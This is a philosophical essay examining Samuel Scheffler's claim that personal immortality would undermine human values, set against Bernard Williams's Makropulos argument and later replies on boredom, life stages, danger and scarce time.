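# Samuel Scheffler's argument that personal immortality would undermine human values

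## Scheffler's question and Bernard Williams's case against living forever

Samuel Scheffler, a moral and political philosopher at New York University, argues that human beings could not keep their values if they could never die. People care about love, work, friendship and achievement as creatures with very little time, and he sees no reason to think these things would still matter to someone with unlimited time. He nevertheless thinks it reasonable to fear death.

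Samuel Scheffler makes the argument in "Fear, Death, and Confidence", the third lecture in his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he first gave the lecture in Chicago, a year before he delivered two Tanner Lectures at Berkeley in 2012. The book contains all three, with commentaries by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Valentine Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny and Scheffler's replies. The Tanner Lectures deal mostly with what he calls the collective afterlife, the continued existence of other human beings after one's own death, while the Chicago lecture deals with one's own death. In his abstract for the Chicago lecture, Scheffler expresses "qualified sympathy" for the English philosopher Bernard Williams's view that death gives the meaning to life, though his qualifications are large.

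Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, the published text of the Tanner Lectures, describes valuing as a cluster of attitudes that includes more than belief. Someone who values a thing normally believes it is valuable, is open to a range of emotions about how it fares, feels those emotions are deserved, and treats facts about it as reasons for action. A person who thinks the cello repertoire is a fine thing does not value it in this sense if its neglect would not sadden them and a concert next door would give them no reason to go out. Confidence in our values is the conviction that the things we care about are worth caring about. Scheffler uses "we" to mean himself and whoever shares his attitudes, in the first instance people who do not expect to survive their own deaths.

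In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, a survey of the debate, Pereira and Timmerman (2020) distinguish two kinds of immortality. A person with contingent immortality does not age or die of natural causes, but can still die by accident, violence or choice. Necessary immortality is living forever in time with no possibility of dying, and this is what Scheffler means by immortality. He does not address the religious idea of eternal life. In an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*, he explained that the critic Terry Eagleton had pointed out to him how far the theological concept of eternity differs from immortality as philosophers use the word.

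### Elina Makropulos

Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case: Reflections on the Tedium of Immortality", which he included in his *Problems of the Self* (1973), takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Elina Makropulos's father, a court physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tests an elixir of life on her. When the play takes place, she is 342 and has had the body of a 42-year-old for three centuries (a 37-year-old in some versions of the play, as Pereira and Timmerman note). She has used a string of aliases with the initials E.M. and has become bored, indifferent and cold. She says that singing and silence come to the same thing in the end. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

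Williams thinks that anyone who lived long enough would end up as Elina did, whatever their temperament or circumstances. His argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of desire.

Much of what people want depends on the assumption that they will be alive. In Scheffler's example, a person who is going to go on living wants the dentist to fill her cavity, but she does not want to go on living in order to have a filling. Williams calls such desires conditional. A categorical desire does not depend on that assumption, so it can give a person a reason to stay alive. David Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, contrasts wanting sunshine tomorrow for a hike with wanting certain injustices to end. If he learned that he would die tonight, he might well stop wanting sunshine tomorrow, but he would still want the injustices to end.

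On Williams's account, categorical desires also explain why death is an evil. Someone with a categorical desire wants something to happen, and death will usually prevent her from bringing it about or being there for it. This gives her a reason to avoid death that does not presuppose her survival. Conditional desires give no such reason, because death removes the desire along with the chance of satisfying it. Beglin acknowledges that other philosophers dispute whether the badness of death depends on categorical desires, but the objection to endless life requires only that these desires give reasons to go on living.

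Williams distinguishes categorical from conditional desires by whether they presuppose that the person will be alive. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) mistakenly sorts them by size, describing categorical desires as akin to life projects, such as writing a great novel, and conditional ones as fleeting wants for food, shelter and sex. Connie Rosati, whose criticism Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin takes up in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), observes that the same thing can be the object of either kind of desire. For example, one author wants to live in order to finish her book, while another wants to finish his book only because he expects to be alive and would like something to show for it. Williams himself, in a later essay, allows that quite everyday sources of happiness can motivate a person to go on living. Equating categorical desires with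 grand projects makes his argument look stronger than it is, because projects such as novels get finished, so it would be no surprise that the desires run out.

Williams sets two conditions that an endless life must meet for someone to have reason to want it. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer named them the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. The identity condition is, in Williams's words, "that it should clearly be me who lives forever". The attractiveness condition is that the future life must fit the aims a person now has in wanting to survive at all. The identity condition excludes a stranger's future, however delightful, but it might allow an endless coma, which would be worth nothing to most people.

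Williams thinks that no human life could meet both conditions forever. He says that Elina has always been much the same sort of person, apart from her accumulating memories and some changes of style. Her character limits what can make sense to her, and after three hundred years everything that could happen and make sense to her has already happened. If the next event resembles earlier ones, she has had it before. If events keep being truly various, Williams argues, her character can stay fixed only if they happen to her without really affecting her. Her categorical desires die in either case. She is left with conditional desires about how to spend her days, but no reason to want more of them.

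Elina might take up entirely new concerns every few centuries. Williams replies that this would fail one of his two conditions: either the person enjoying those concerns would no longer be Elina, or she would still be Elina but her life would offer nothing to the aims Elina has now. Pereira and Timmerman think this claim is more plausible if she becomes a different person only figuratively, and they support it with a case from Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill him within five years. A treatment would give him about sixty happy years but radically change his personality. He would hate the sports he loves, befriend people he finds irksome, and make plans that now seem bizarre to him. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate over the treatment or refuse it. Ben Bradley does not share the intuition. He argues that as long as the same person survives, a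 change of character makes no difference to what is good for that person.

Williams concludes that nobody could have a reason to live a human life eternally. Together with his account of why death is bad, this has the uncomfortable implication that death tends to come "either too early or too late". His argument depends mainly on the premise that a person's character allows only a finite number of things worth living for, and a story about one fictional woman cannot establish that for everybody.

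### Pleasures that bear repeating

Fischer challenged that premise. As Pereira and Timmerman report his argument, some pleasures are self-exhausting. After climbing Everest or solving a certain mathematical problem, a person may feel no wish to do it again. Other pleasures are repeatable. Someone who plays a favourite song on a loop will soon be sick of it, but someone who returns to it after a while can enjoy it as much as before. The same goes for fireworks on New Year's Eve. If enough of what people live for is repeatable, having done everything once is no reason to stop living.

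An obvious objection is that spacing only delays the problem. Shelly Kagan imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art and finds that even the ones she has not seen are no longer new in a way that can engage her. Pereira and Timmerman generalize this into the principle that, for any desire, there is some number of satisfactions after which one more adds nothing. They reject the principle as ad hoc because nothing seems to determine the number or the rate of decline. They also cite Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's view that it would be absurd to claim that after a certain number of close friends, another must be worthless. These criticisms seem right, if incomplete. The principle is based only on the total number of satisfactions, but everyone's experience of tiring of something also involves frequency, and no one has heard a song at sensible intervals for ten thousand years.

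Forgetting may also help prevent boredom. Christopher Belshaw points out that being bored by a twentieth *Hamlet* depends on remembering the other nineteen in some detail. Roy Perrett finds the prospect of a life with such forgetting nauseating, because the person would be forever making progress and losing track of it. But his objection is about meaninglessness and doesn't address Belshaw's point about boredom.

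So Fischer's reply partly succeeds. Williams maintained that an endless life would bore anyone, and one coherent example of a person it would not bore is enough to refute him. The repeated pleasures must, however, be things the person wants to live for. Elina might enjoy the fireworks if she happened to be at the window, yet have no wish to live until next New Year to see them again. But plenty of people do want to live for such modest pleasures, and Williams's definition of categorical desire does not exclude such desires.

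Beglin defends Williams differently. He thinks critics take Williams to mean that an immortal person would run out of worthwhile things, when Williams meant that she would no longer be able to relate to them. Williams described boredom as a reaction to "the poverty of one's relation to the environment", in which a person loses the ability to commit herself to anything, even when worthwhile things surround her. On this reading, a large supply of good songs does not settle whether an immortal person would be bored. But Williams still has to explain why she would stop being able to care while the songs are still good. He had seemed to explain this by saying that only a finite number of things can make sense to a person with a particular character.

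Beglin also worries about risk. Even if we discovered that some people would never tire of an endless life, no one could tell from this whether he was one of them, and if he gave up the possibility of dying and then became bored, he would have no way out. Pereira and Timmerman answer that staying mortal is also a gamble, since it may mean forgoing an infinite amount of good, though neither side can say much about the odds.

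### Scheffler's two comments on Williams

Scheffler makes two points about the Makropulos argument. The first is that the boredom it describes is a hazard of very long lives, not of immortality itself. If a person's character allows only a limited number of categorical desires, they will run out after some finite time, whether at age 342 or age 3,420,000. Members of a species that normally lived for four million years would reach that point and still be mortal. If people ordinarily lived for a thousand years, Elina would have died rather young.

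Williams could accept this without much embarrassment. He says himself that Elina's problem "lay in having been at it for too long", and someone who cannot die is certain to be at it for too long. What endlessness adds on his account is a guarantee that the bad date will arrive, with no escape afterwards. But this makes his case against immortality entirely dependent on his case against long life. If Fischer is right that the desires need not run out, Williams has no separate objection left. Elina, moreover, has only contingent immortality, as her refusal of the elixir proves. Nothing in her story identifies a good that people would lose simply because they could not die, and that is the kind of good Scheffler needs for an argument of his own. (As IEET observes, nothing in either philosopher's argument tells against trying to push the human lifespan past its present limit of about 115 years.)

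Scheffler's other comment is more sympathetic. He suggests that Williams identified a real problem but was wrong to locate it in immortality, because the conflict between having a character and being engaged with the world is already present in lives of ordinary length. People want to go on living as themselves, and categorical desires give them reasons to do so. Yet acting on those desires means becoming absorbed in something else, such as work, another person or a game, and people live best when they are too absorbed to think of themselves at all. If a person's character stays constant and the desires that suit it eventually die, she has nothing left to be absorbed in. She is left with only herself, and selves, Scheffler writes, are "terminally, boring". This leads to his paradox (pages 94 and 95 of the book) that whatever gives a person reasons to go on living also gives her, in a way,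 "reasons not to live as oneself".

The IEET essay takes this to mean that the self disappears in absorption, so permanent absorption would amount to the self's death. The passage doesn't require so strong a reading. A surgeon who forgets herself during an operation has turned her attention elsewhere, but she is still there, using the skills and acting on the concerns that make her who she is. Living as oneself conflicts with living well only when the self must stay constant for so long that its interests run out.

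The IEET essay goes on to question whether this must stay constant. On a broadly Lockean view of personal identity, a person survives from one day to the next if enough of his memories, beliefs and desires carry over. He may share none of them with the person he will be in fifty years and still be the same person, provided that each stage shares enough with the next. Sophie-Grace Chappell makes a similar point about projects, which need not all finish at once and can overlap like the threads in a rope. If that is right, a person can acquire new categorical desires indefinitely without ceasing to exist, and she will always have something to live for.

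Scheffler has a possible answer, because his claim is conditional. He says that categorical desire must die if people have enough constancy of character to define selves worth wanting to sustain. He could concede that someone remains the same person through a long series of gradual changes, but deny that anyone now has reason to want to become the person who results. Marya Schechtman's point that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly would support this answer. Pereira and Timmerman give the examples of someone who learns that she will become a political extremist or a golf obsessive, and who might take no comfort in the change being gradual.

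Some changes are bad, but that does not mean change itself deprives a person of reasons to live on. If it did, as an objection from David Benatar shows, small children would have no reason to grow up, since they have none of the categorical desires they will have as adults. One of the survey's two authors wanted as a boy to play soccer professionally and had no idea what being a philosopher involved. His future might have seemed alien to him, but he still had good reason to grow up. If a child's future can be good for him despite such large changes, Scheffler needs to explain why an adult's cannot be, and he does not do so in the passage about absorption.

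The reply therefore removes the word "terminally" and leaves a milder version of the conflict. A woman of sixty can keep the interests that have defined her after they stop absorbing her, or she can take up new ones and become a somewhat different person. She loses something either way, and most people do a bit of both. Scheffler is right that this is a feature of mortal life, but it gives no reason to think that anyone needs to die.

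Mitchell-Yellin argues that it is also difficult to describe Elina's condition in terms of desire. If staying the same person means keeping one's categorical desires, and Elina has lost all of hers, then she no longer exists to be bored. If she still has them but they no longer move her, she is alienated from her own desires, and something other than desire must explain what makes a desire truly a person's own. He proposes values, which he understands much as Scheffler does, and concludes that the gravest threat to a long life is that the world may no longer contain what one finds worthwhile.

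Scheffler's argument is also about values, but it concerns the person who holds them. Williams fears that a person's desires would run out while her character stayed the same, whereas Scheffler doubts that values could keep their place in an endless life even if desires never ran out. He told Marshall that people who wish to live forever often want some version of their present lives to continue forever. He thinks this wish is confused, because mortality has shaped those lives throughout, including the concepts people use to describe themselves. He bases this claim on the stages of a life, on danger and loss, and on the scarcity of time. A well-spaced supply of favourite songs would not answer it, because Scheffler doubts that someone who could not die would have favourites.

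## Life stages, danger and loss in a life without death

Scheffler never sets out his argument formally, but it has three steps:

1. What people value, and how they value it, depends on features that human lives have because death limits them.
2. The life of someone who could not die would lack those features.
3. So people's present values would not carry over into such a life.

Scheffler supports the first two steps by appealing to the stages of a life, danger and loss, and the scarcity of time. In each case he has to show that our values depend on the feature and that the feature depends on death. Luca Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, allows that mortality may be enough to produce the features Scheffler describes, but points out that Scheffler needs it to be necessary for them. The dependence must also continue, because a feature can outlast its original cause. A family,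 for example, may start having dinner together on Sundays because nobody works that day, and keep up the habit after everyone has retired.

Scheffler draws three conclusions of different strengths. The mildest is that an immortal life would not be a human life, or would "in a sense, be no life at all". A stronger one is that we would lose confidence in our present values, since things like love, work and humour matter to us because of "their role in our finite and bounded lives" (page 100). The strongest is that immortals might have no values. On page 99 he says only that it is "at best unclear" how far ideas of value would guide them, but on page 205 he makes mortality a condition of being guided by "any value at all". These conclusions need different evidence, because an immortal might lead a life that nobody would call human and still love his friends, or might give up every value we have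 and acquire others.

Scheffler supports his mildest conclusion by comparing a life to a circle. He thinks a life needs limits in time just as a circle needs a circumference. Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, object that if one defines immortality as inhuman from the start, it begs the question to find it meaningless by human standards. That is a fair objection to the circle comparison. Someone who hopes to go on forever with her friends and her work will not mind much if philosophers refuse to call it a life. But Scheffler also tries to identify the particular things she would lose, and that does matter to her. August Gorman (2022), in *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life*, treats being recognizably human as a matter of degree. People who want bodily immortality want more human life, so the more of its features they would lose,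 the less reason they have to want it.

### Learning to read at six and at sixty

Scheffler observes that human beings are born, mature, decline and die, and that each stage brings its own tasks, challenges and rewards (page 96). Cultures differ about where one stage ends and the next begins, and about how long each should last. In his view, what counts as an accomplishment depends on the stage of life it belongs to, and the stages belong to a life with "a beginning, a middle, and an end" (page 100).

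In an essay for IEET, John Danaher says that learning to read is an achievement for a child but would not be one for an adult. That is true of adults who learned as children. A man who learns at sixty has also achieved something, perhaps something harder, but it is a different achievement. A six-year-old who learns to read has done what her teachers expected at about the expected age, and she has her schooling ahead of her. The man no longer has to hide from his neighbours that he can't read, and he regrets the fifty years in which he could not read books. Scheffler is right that the difference comes from their ages. But both can now read, and the value of being able to read a letter or a novel does not seem to depend on one's stage of life.

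Suppose that the girl grows up, stops ageing at forty and can never die. Learning to read at six was still as much an achievement for her as for anyone, because it depended on her being small and ignorant at the time. Ferrero finds it plausible that we could conceive of, and want, a life that stays at the mature stage forever. She will miss old age and what comes with it, and an endless life has no midpoint to make her middle-aged. Scheffler thinks such losses would spread, since each stage takes its meaning from its relation to the others. To some extent they would, because bringing up a child who will work for forty years differs from bringing up one who will work for forty thousand. But the change would have to go much further to undermine the value of reading, and Scheffler does not show that it would. Danaher accepts most of Scheffler's argument, but in the IEET essay he finds this part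 less persuasive, because with enough ingenuity immortals might divide an endless life into finite stages.

Talk of a beginning, a middle and an end also suggests a story. Some philosophers, including Jeff Malpas and, in her earlier work, Martha Nussbaum, have held that a life needs an ending for much the same reason a story does. Ferrero says Scheffler may not have meant this, but answers it anyway. He denies that a person needs one story covering her whole life. She tries to keep her commitments consistent over some stretch of past and future, which shifts forward as time passes. At fifty she may feel bound by a promise she made at forty-five, have outgrown the plans she made at fifteen, and have little idea what she will care about at ninety. An immortal could live the same way, always somewhere in the middle of a finite stretch.

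Ferrero also argues that a story can reach a resolution without ending. In a *perpetuum mobile*, a piece of music in continuous motion, one harmony after another resolves while the music keeps going. Similarly, two brothers who make up after ten years of silence end their estrangement, but their relationship continues.

Gorman thinks endings matter more than this, because they affect people's decisions. Teachers advise undergraduates not to start a doctorate in philosophy unless the subject really means something to them, partly because it will take up at least 5 to 15 per cent of their lives. An immortal could spend two hundred years on a project and later see it as a minor part of their life. Fischer has suggested that immortals could think of their lives as a series of novels with the same protagonist. Gorman replies that endings people set for themselves would always be negotiable, would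 lack the uncertainty of death, and would come at different times for different people. This is a good objection to invented endings, but many chapters of mortal lives end without anyone planning it, as when children leave home or a firm closes, and the same could happen to immortals. The advice about graduate school depends on life being short, so it shows the importance of scarce time rather than of stories.

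Oskam and Buben go further and treat the stages as abstractions. They borrow a distinction from the French philosopher Henri Bergson between measured time, which people picture as a line divided into segments, and lived time, which flows without a break. Bergson's example is puberty, for which the body has been preparing since before birth. On this view stages are snapshots, and immortals could look back and sort their pasts into them as well as anyone. Oskam and Buben add that death usually interrupts several projects without completing any, and that nobody experiences her own life as complete, because it is complete only once she is dead.

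Even if all this is true, it does little harm to Scheffler's argument. Stages of life can be distinct even if the change from one to the next is gradual. His stages are partly social expectations about what a person of a certain age should be doing, and these guide people however gradually they age. His argument also requires only that people know their lives will end and plan accordingly, which they do, not that anyone experience the completion of her life. Oskam and Buben's less ambitious point is stronger. Expectations about the stages of life already vary between cultures and periods, so it is hard to see why a further change should destroy people's values.

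### A firefighter who cannot die

People spend much of their lives avoiding illness, injury and danger and trying to secure health and safety. Scheffler claims (page 97) that these concepts "derive much of their content" from our knowledge that we could die at any moment and will certainly die eventually. He says the same of harm, risk and loss, and he doubts that we would understand gain or benefit without them.

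Consider a firefighter who goes into a burning house to fetch a child. The fire may kill her, and her courage consists largely in going in anyway. If she cannot die, and fire cannot hurt her either, she is running an errand. If nothing can hurt the child, there is not even an errand to run. A whole profession would disappear, along with a good part of what people admire in those who practise it. (She would still have work in a mixed population. Preston Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, imagines immortals who devote themselves to improving the lives of mortals.)

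Now suppose that she cannot die but can still burn. She still has much to fear. She might come out in agony, with injuries that last forever, and nobody could console her by saying that it will end some day. In the Greek myth, Prometheus is immortal and an eagle eats his liver every day, and readers easily see that this harms him.

Scheffler anticipates the objection, saying that it is not "a trivial assumption" that immortals would still be susceptible to pleasure and pain. Greene thinks this makes sense only if immortals' brains would have to work drastically differently from ours. Scheffler is partly right, since pain often warns animals of damage that might kill them, and an indestructible body would have less use for the warning. But that concerns why creatures feel pain, and immortals who did feel it would still suffer, whatever its function.

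According to Ferrero, whether a burn hurts now has nothing to do with how long the person will live. He thinks disappointment is equally independent of death, and so is losing one's standing with other people through betrayal, neglect or discrimination. A woman whose husband betrays her has lost something today, even if he comes back in a year and they have eternity to reconcile. Ferrero allows that later events can make such a loss larger or smaller. But if immortals could suffer it, they could also comfort one another, so they would still have reason for love, intimacy and solidarity. The world could also stop offering them what they find worthwhile, which is the loss Mitchell-Yellin fears most.

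Oskam and Buben think that immortals might feel their losses more than mortals do, because an immortal who forfeits another person's affection for good would have to live without it forever, whereas a mortal's regrets end at death. They suggest that the stakes might be infinitely higher, which is surely an exaggeration. In the long life Greene recommends, memories fade much as ours do, so after five centuries an immortal might struggle to remember the other person's name. But it was still a loss when it happened, and that is enough for a reply to Scheffler.

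Scheffler is right that concepts such as injury get "much of their content" from death. An injury can hurt, disable or kill, and without the killing the concept would lose perhaps its gravest part. But people whom accidents could still hurt and disable would go on needing the concept, so it does not follow that a life without death would call the meaning of *all* these concepts into question, as Scheffler goes on to say. Some values would certainly disappear. If everyone were immortal, nobody could lay down her life, save anyone else's or mourn the dead. An immortal life would therefore be a good deal less like a human one, and our present regard for courage might not survive intact. But this is no reason to think that immortals would value nothing. People who can suffer and lose one another's love have things to avoid, and so presumably things to want.

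### Which lives the argument covers

In a note on page 95, Scheffler assumes that "either one actually dies, or one necessarily lives forever". In the IEET essay, Danaher distinguishes ordinary life, necessary immortality and two forms of contingent immortality. In the first contingent form, accidents, violence and perhaps some diseases can still kill people. In the second, people die only if they choose to end their lives. Danaher observes that most advocates of life extension want one of the contingent forms, so an argument against necessary immortality will not persuade them. The argument applies better to the traditional doctrines of heaven and hell.

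Scheffler leaves out the person who could die but by luck never does, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call robustly immortal. In practice, this omission is smaller than it looks. If a person who does not age has the same small chance *p* of a fatal accident every year, her chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. With a risk of one in a thousand, she has about an even chance of lasting 693 years and practically no chance of lasting 20,000. Most people who stopped ageing would therefore be mortals with very long lives, and Scheffler's "either one actually dies" already covers them.

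His point about danger does not apply to such lives, since the firefighter is in as much danger as ever. Ferrero notes that someone who might live forever has more to lose by dying than we do, and that her survival would be an achievement, owed partly to skill. He also considers the view that being an agent involves a constant effort to hold oneself together. Even if that is right, it requires only that a person could fail, not that she eventually will. The point about stages still partly applies, since people who do not age will never be old. It does not apply to a life ten times as long as ours in which ageing takes ten times as long, because such a life still has a beginning, a middle and an end. People who can die only by choice are closer to Scheffler's immortals. Fire cannot kill them, so most of what he says about danger applies to them, though they can leave a life that has gone bad.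 Danaher thinks that even contingent immortality would be something of a bet, because people would risk exchanging familiar values for unfamiliar ones.

Mikel Burley (2015), in *"The End of Immortality!" Eternal Life and the Makropulos Debate*, doubts that philosophers can settle these questions, and calls the debate that Williams started "a battle of speculative fantasies". If we imagine immortals in a world much like ours, he argues, they will not be immortal, since nothing in our world lasts forever. If we imagine them in an entirely different world, we no longer know what to say about them. He asks where the robustly immortal woman would live once the sun has consumed the earth. He also argues that nobody can judge whether an endless life is desirable, because nobody can conceive of it as a whole. Fischer replies that it is enough to judge the life up to any given moment, but Burley answers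 that this evaluates only finite lives.

Yet Burley agrees with Scheffler about values. Following Nussbaum, he complains that the debaters overlook how far mortality enters into everything we care about. This is hard to reconcile with his scepticism, because if we do not know what to say about beings in so different a world, we cannot say that they would have no values. The firefighter example supports his scepticism up to a point, since the danger she is in depends entirely on what we stipulate about fire and her skin. But betrayal requires two people, one of whom trusts the other, and we can see that an immortal could suffer it without knowing physical facts about the immortal's world, such as what has become of the sun.

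## Scarce time, choice and the forming of values

Scheffler's strongest support for his argument concerns time, and it would apply even to immortals who could feel pain and lose one another's love. He thinks that people form values largely because they have to decide what to do with a short life. His reasoning on pages 99 and 109 goes roughly as follows:

1. Because people die, they have less time than they would need to do everything worth doing.
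2. So they have to choose, and choosing some things means giving up others.
3. These choices force them to set priorities.
4. Nobody can set priorities without some view of what is worth doing and caring about.
5. So awareness of death helps to form people's ideas of value from the start.

Scheffler adds that people make every decision against the background of limited time, so an immortal existence would contain "effectively, no human decisions". He told Marshall that much of the pressure to form values at all comes from knowing how little time we have. In the IEET essay, Danaher puts the point in terms of opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. An immortal would always have another chance.

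The first step already refers to things worth doing, which limits what the argument can show. Time is scarce only for someone who wants to use it for something. A man who cared about nothing would not find forty years too few, and reminding him of his death would not give him any plans. But scarcity can make a person who cares vaguely about many things find out which matter most to her. A patient who learns that she has a year left may discover that she would rather see her brother than visit Venice. This shows that awareness of death helps to form values, but not that nobody would have values without it.

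Scheffler also concedes, in a note on page 99, that immortality would leave some scarcity of time. Oskam and Buben read him as saying that it would remove the most important kind.

### Two callings

Suppose a woman has forty years left and two callings, glaciology and archaeology, each of which takes thirty years. She has to give one up. If she could not die, she could pursue both and would only have to choose the order. Richard Wollheim made this point in 1984, in a passage that Greene quotes. He thought immortals would stop asking whether to do this or that and ask which to do first. They would decide by looking at what the present happened to offer, and so, he wrote, "weather reports would gain an immense importance in our lives."

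Now suppose that the glacier she wants to study will melt within thirty years, and that by then a new reservoir will have flooded the ruins. Each project still needs thirty years of her full attention, so she must give up one of them forever, even though she is immortal. She is under more pressure than the mortal woman in the first case, who had ten years to spare. A mortal with the same two projects would face the same choice for the same reason, regardless of when she would die.

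The main objection to Scheffler's third supporting argument is that scarcity does not require death. Niko Kolodny raises it in his commentary in *Death and the Afterlife*, which he edited. According to a 2014 summary of that commentary, he allows that valuing may need some kind of scarcity, but denies that it has to be a scarcity of time. He also points out that immortals would still have deadlines, and that an immortal who missed a unique chance might regret it forever.

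Oskam and Buben develop the point that immortals would still face deadlines. Someone who wants to be the world's greatest hot-dog eater has to achieve it before the contests or hot dogs disappear. They add that time moves in one direction for everyone and nobody can work on every project at once, so immortals would also have to decide what to do first. But a deadline matters only if nothing just as good comes along later, and someone who missed the hot-dog contests might be happy to compete at eating pies instead.

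Ferrero builds this condition into his definition of scarcity. Opportunities are scarce when a choice permanently rules out something that nothing else can fully replace, regardless of how many options the person has or how good they are. Opportunities are abundant, by contrast, when three conditions hold. The person loses nothing by choosing one option, because the others are equivalent or will be available again. Mistakes and delays do no lasting harm. The person also has the time and ability to go through all the options in any order.

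The immortal whose callings can wait has abundant time for them, but a mortal can have abundant time too. A man with forty years left who wants only to visit Lisbon and learn to bake bread has plenty of time for both, so his death does not force him to set priorities. Ferrero concludes that death is neither necessary nor sufficient for scarcity. Death affects people's choices only when it prevents them from doing something they could otherwise have done.

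Ferrero argues that an endless life need not bring back every lost opportunity. Borges's immortals believe that "in an infinite period of time, all things happen to all men", and Ferrero finds philosophers such as Todd May and Aaron Smuts assuming much the same. He replies that endless time could go in at least three ways. Every possible combination of events might occur, the same events might repeat in a cycle, or the paths might keep branching while those not taken stayed closed. Infinite time does not rule out the third. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on never ends, yet it never returns to 1 or reaches ½. In the same way, new glaciers might form forever without any of them containing the layers of ice that the woman wanted to study.

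Smuts also argues that immortals with fixed abilities would run out of things to accomplish. Ferrero asks why their abilities should be fixed, and why even people with fixed abilities could not have a project that never ends. He admits that scarcity does not make a life attractive. An immortal might face hard choices forever and find all the options miserable, or the good things in life might run out while the choices continued. He claims only that we can conceive of an endless life with real choices, perhaps in a universe very unlike ours. But Scheffler thinks the wish for immortality cannot be satisfied even in principle, so one conceivable case would refute him.

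### Putting things off

Gorman reports a similar doubt from Fischer, who wonders why, if urgency and poignancy need limits, those limits have to come from death. Gorman replies with a story about two immortal lovers. One asks the other to commit, but the other wants to spend 2,000 years doing something else first and points out that they will have just as many years together either way. This is true, since infinity minus 2,000 is still infinity, but the reluctant lover gives the same answer every 2,000 years.

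Gorman thinks the reluctant lover is correct, but totals are the wrong thing to compare. If the couple commit now, they will be together for the next 2,000 years and every year after that. If they wait, they lose the first 2,000 years and gain nothing later to make up for it. The other lover is right to be annoyed, unless the alternative is worth 2,000 years apart.

Repeated postponement is a harder problem. Greene mentions what the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Someone whose savings keep growing can always give a better party by waiting another year. Death is useful here because it forces a mortal to stop waiting at some point, while an immortal who did not mind when things happened might wait forever and never give the party. Greene's remedy is a slight preference for having good things sooner. Most people already have this preference,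 and he sees no reason why they would lose it by living longer. He thinks Wollheim and Scheffler both tacitly assume that immortals would be indifferent to timing. An immortal who gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years away would decide much as a mortal with a thousand years to live would.

Impatience might lead immortals to get round to things, but it would not force them to give anything up, since a thousand years is ample time for two thirty-year callings. Greene has better examples of why they might have to. In one, a person lives an ordinary life until the moment she would have died, then enters a machine that keeps her in permanent bliss. If she has forty years before she enters it, she must give up glaciology or archaeology, just as the mortal woman must. In another, a philosophy professor has lived so long that he no longer knows his age and remembers the distant past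 about as well as we remember early childhood. He thinks he may die one day but is not certain. He has fifty years left on his contract and little idea what he will do afterwards. The contract gives him a limited period to plan for, whether he dies or not.

Scheffler could say that the machine amounts to death, because the woman inside it no longer takes part in anything she values. But then her time is scarce because her active life will end, and people's active lives often end before they die. A footballer plans his career knowing that it will be over by the time he is about thirty-five, although he expects to live for another fifty years.

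### Whether the wish to live forever is confused

In his published replies to the commentators, Scheffler maintains his strongest conclusion, that immortals might have no values. He calls the wish for immortality a fantasy that is "inherently confused and in principle unsatisfiable" (page 208), but he told Marshall that the wish is entirely understandable as an expression of our love of life.

The charge of confusion rests on how thoroughly mortality has shaped people's present lives. It works against someone who wants her present life to go on unchanged, but less well against someone who would accept many changes. It also does not address the glacier example, in which an immortal woman has to choose, set priorities and decide which project is more worth doing. These are the same steps by which Scheffler gets from death to value. Since he grants that some scarcity would remain, he needs to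 explain why scarcity caused by death can lead people to form values when scarcity caused by melting ice cannot. Ferrero, who agrees with Kolodny here, notices that Scheffler sometimes slips from finite time to scarce time, as if they were the same.

The best reason available to Scheffler for thinking that immortality would undermine our values is probably that death limits the time we have for everything. An immortal might face one hard choice and then perhaps none for three centuries, whereas a mortal uses up part of a fixed supply of time even by spending an afternoon. Immortals might well be more careless with their time. But this difference is one of degree, and it suggests that immortals would feel the force of their values less often, not that they would have no values.

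According to the summary of his commentary, Kolodny also replies that even if the wish for immortality is incoherent, people can still have it and regret that it will not come true. They can also wish, more modestly, to live a bit longer, and keep wishing it. A woman who wishes for ten more years on every birthday never wants anything incoherent, because she is asking for a finite life each time, yet she would never die if she got her wish every year.

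### What values owe to death

Scheffler claims on page 109 that awareness of mortality has "a formative influence" on people's attitudes. But values may outlast the conditions that formed them. Suppose a man of fifty learns for certain that he will never die. He came to love his daughter and chess when he thought his life would be short, but it is hard to see why the news should make him love either of them less. Oskam and Buben accept that death may have affected how our values developed, but they argue that values absolutely require life, not death.

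Some of what he values would change. Suppose that, when he thought he had forty years left, he spent ten of them nursing his sick wife. He believed he was giving her a quarter of his remaining life, but his life turns out to have no fixed length. Gorman asks whether the significance of such a commitment depends on the proportion of a life it takes up or on the absolute amount of time. If it depends on the proportion, an immortal's ten years would mean very little. But his wife may reasonably care more that he fed her, washed her and sat up with her at night for ten years, which is still true. So sacrifice would lose part of its meaning, but by no means all of it.

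Young children are evidence against the idea that awareness of death shapes values from the outset. In a passage that Greene quotes, Kolodny observes that young children care intensely about their parents' attention, controlling their surroundings and learning new skills, although they have little grasp of their own mortality. Kolodny allows that they may understand more about death than they seem to, or that their caring may be too simple to count as valuing. But a five-year-old who has built a den thinks it is wonderful, is upset when the rain gets in, and sees the rain as a reason to fetch a sheet. That comes close to valuing as Scheffler describes it. Scheffler could answer that she learned what to care about from adults who knew they would die. That may be so, but it would explain where her values came from without showing that she still needs death to have them.

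Being mortal is different from believing that one is. If the belief is what forms values, a false belief should work just as well. An immortal who wrongly thought she had forty years left would agonize over her two callings as a mortal would. Greene also thinks that someone who wrongly believed she could not die could have a valuable life. He concludes that Scheffler cannot be talking only about the experience of valuing, since a false belief could produce that experience. On Greene's reading, Scheffler must mean that a life without temporal scarcity would not *be* of value, or that valuing anything in it would be inappropriate.

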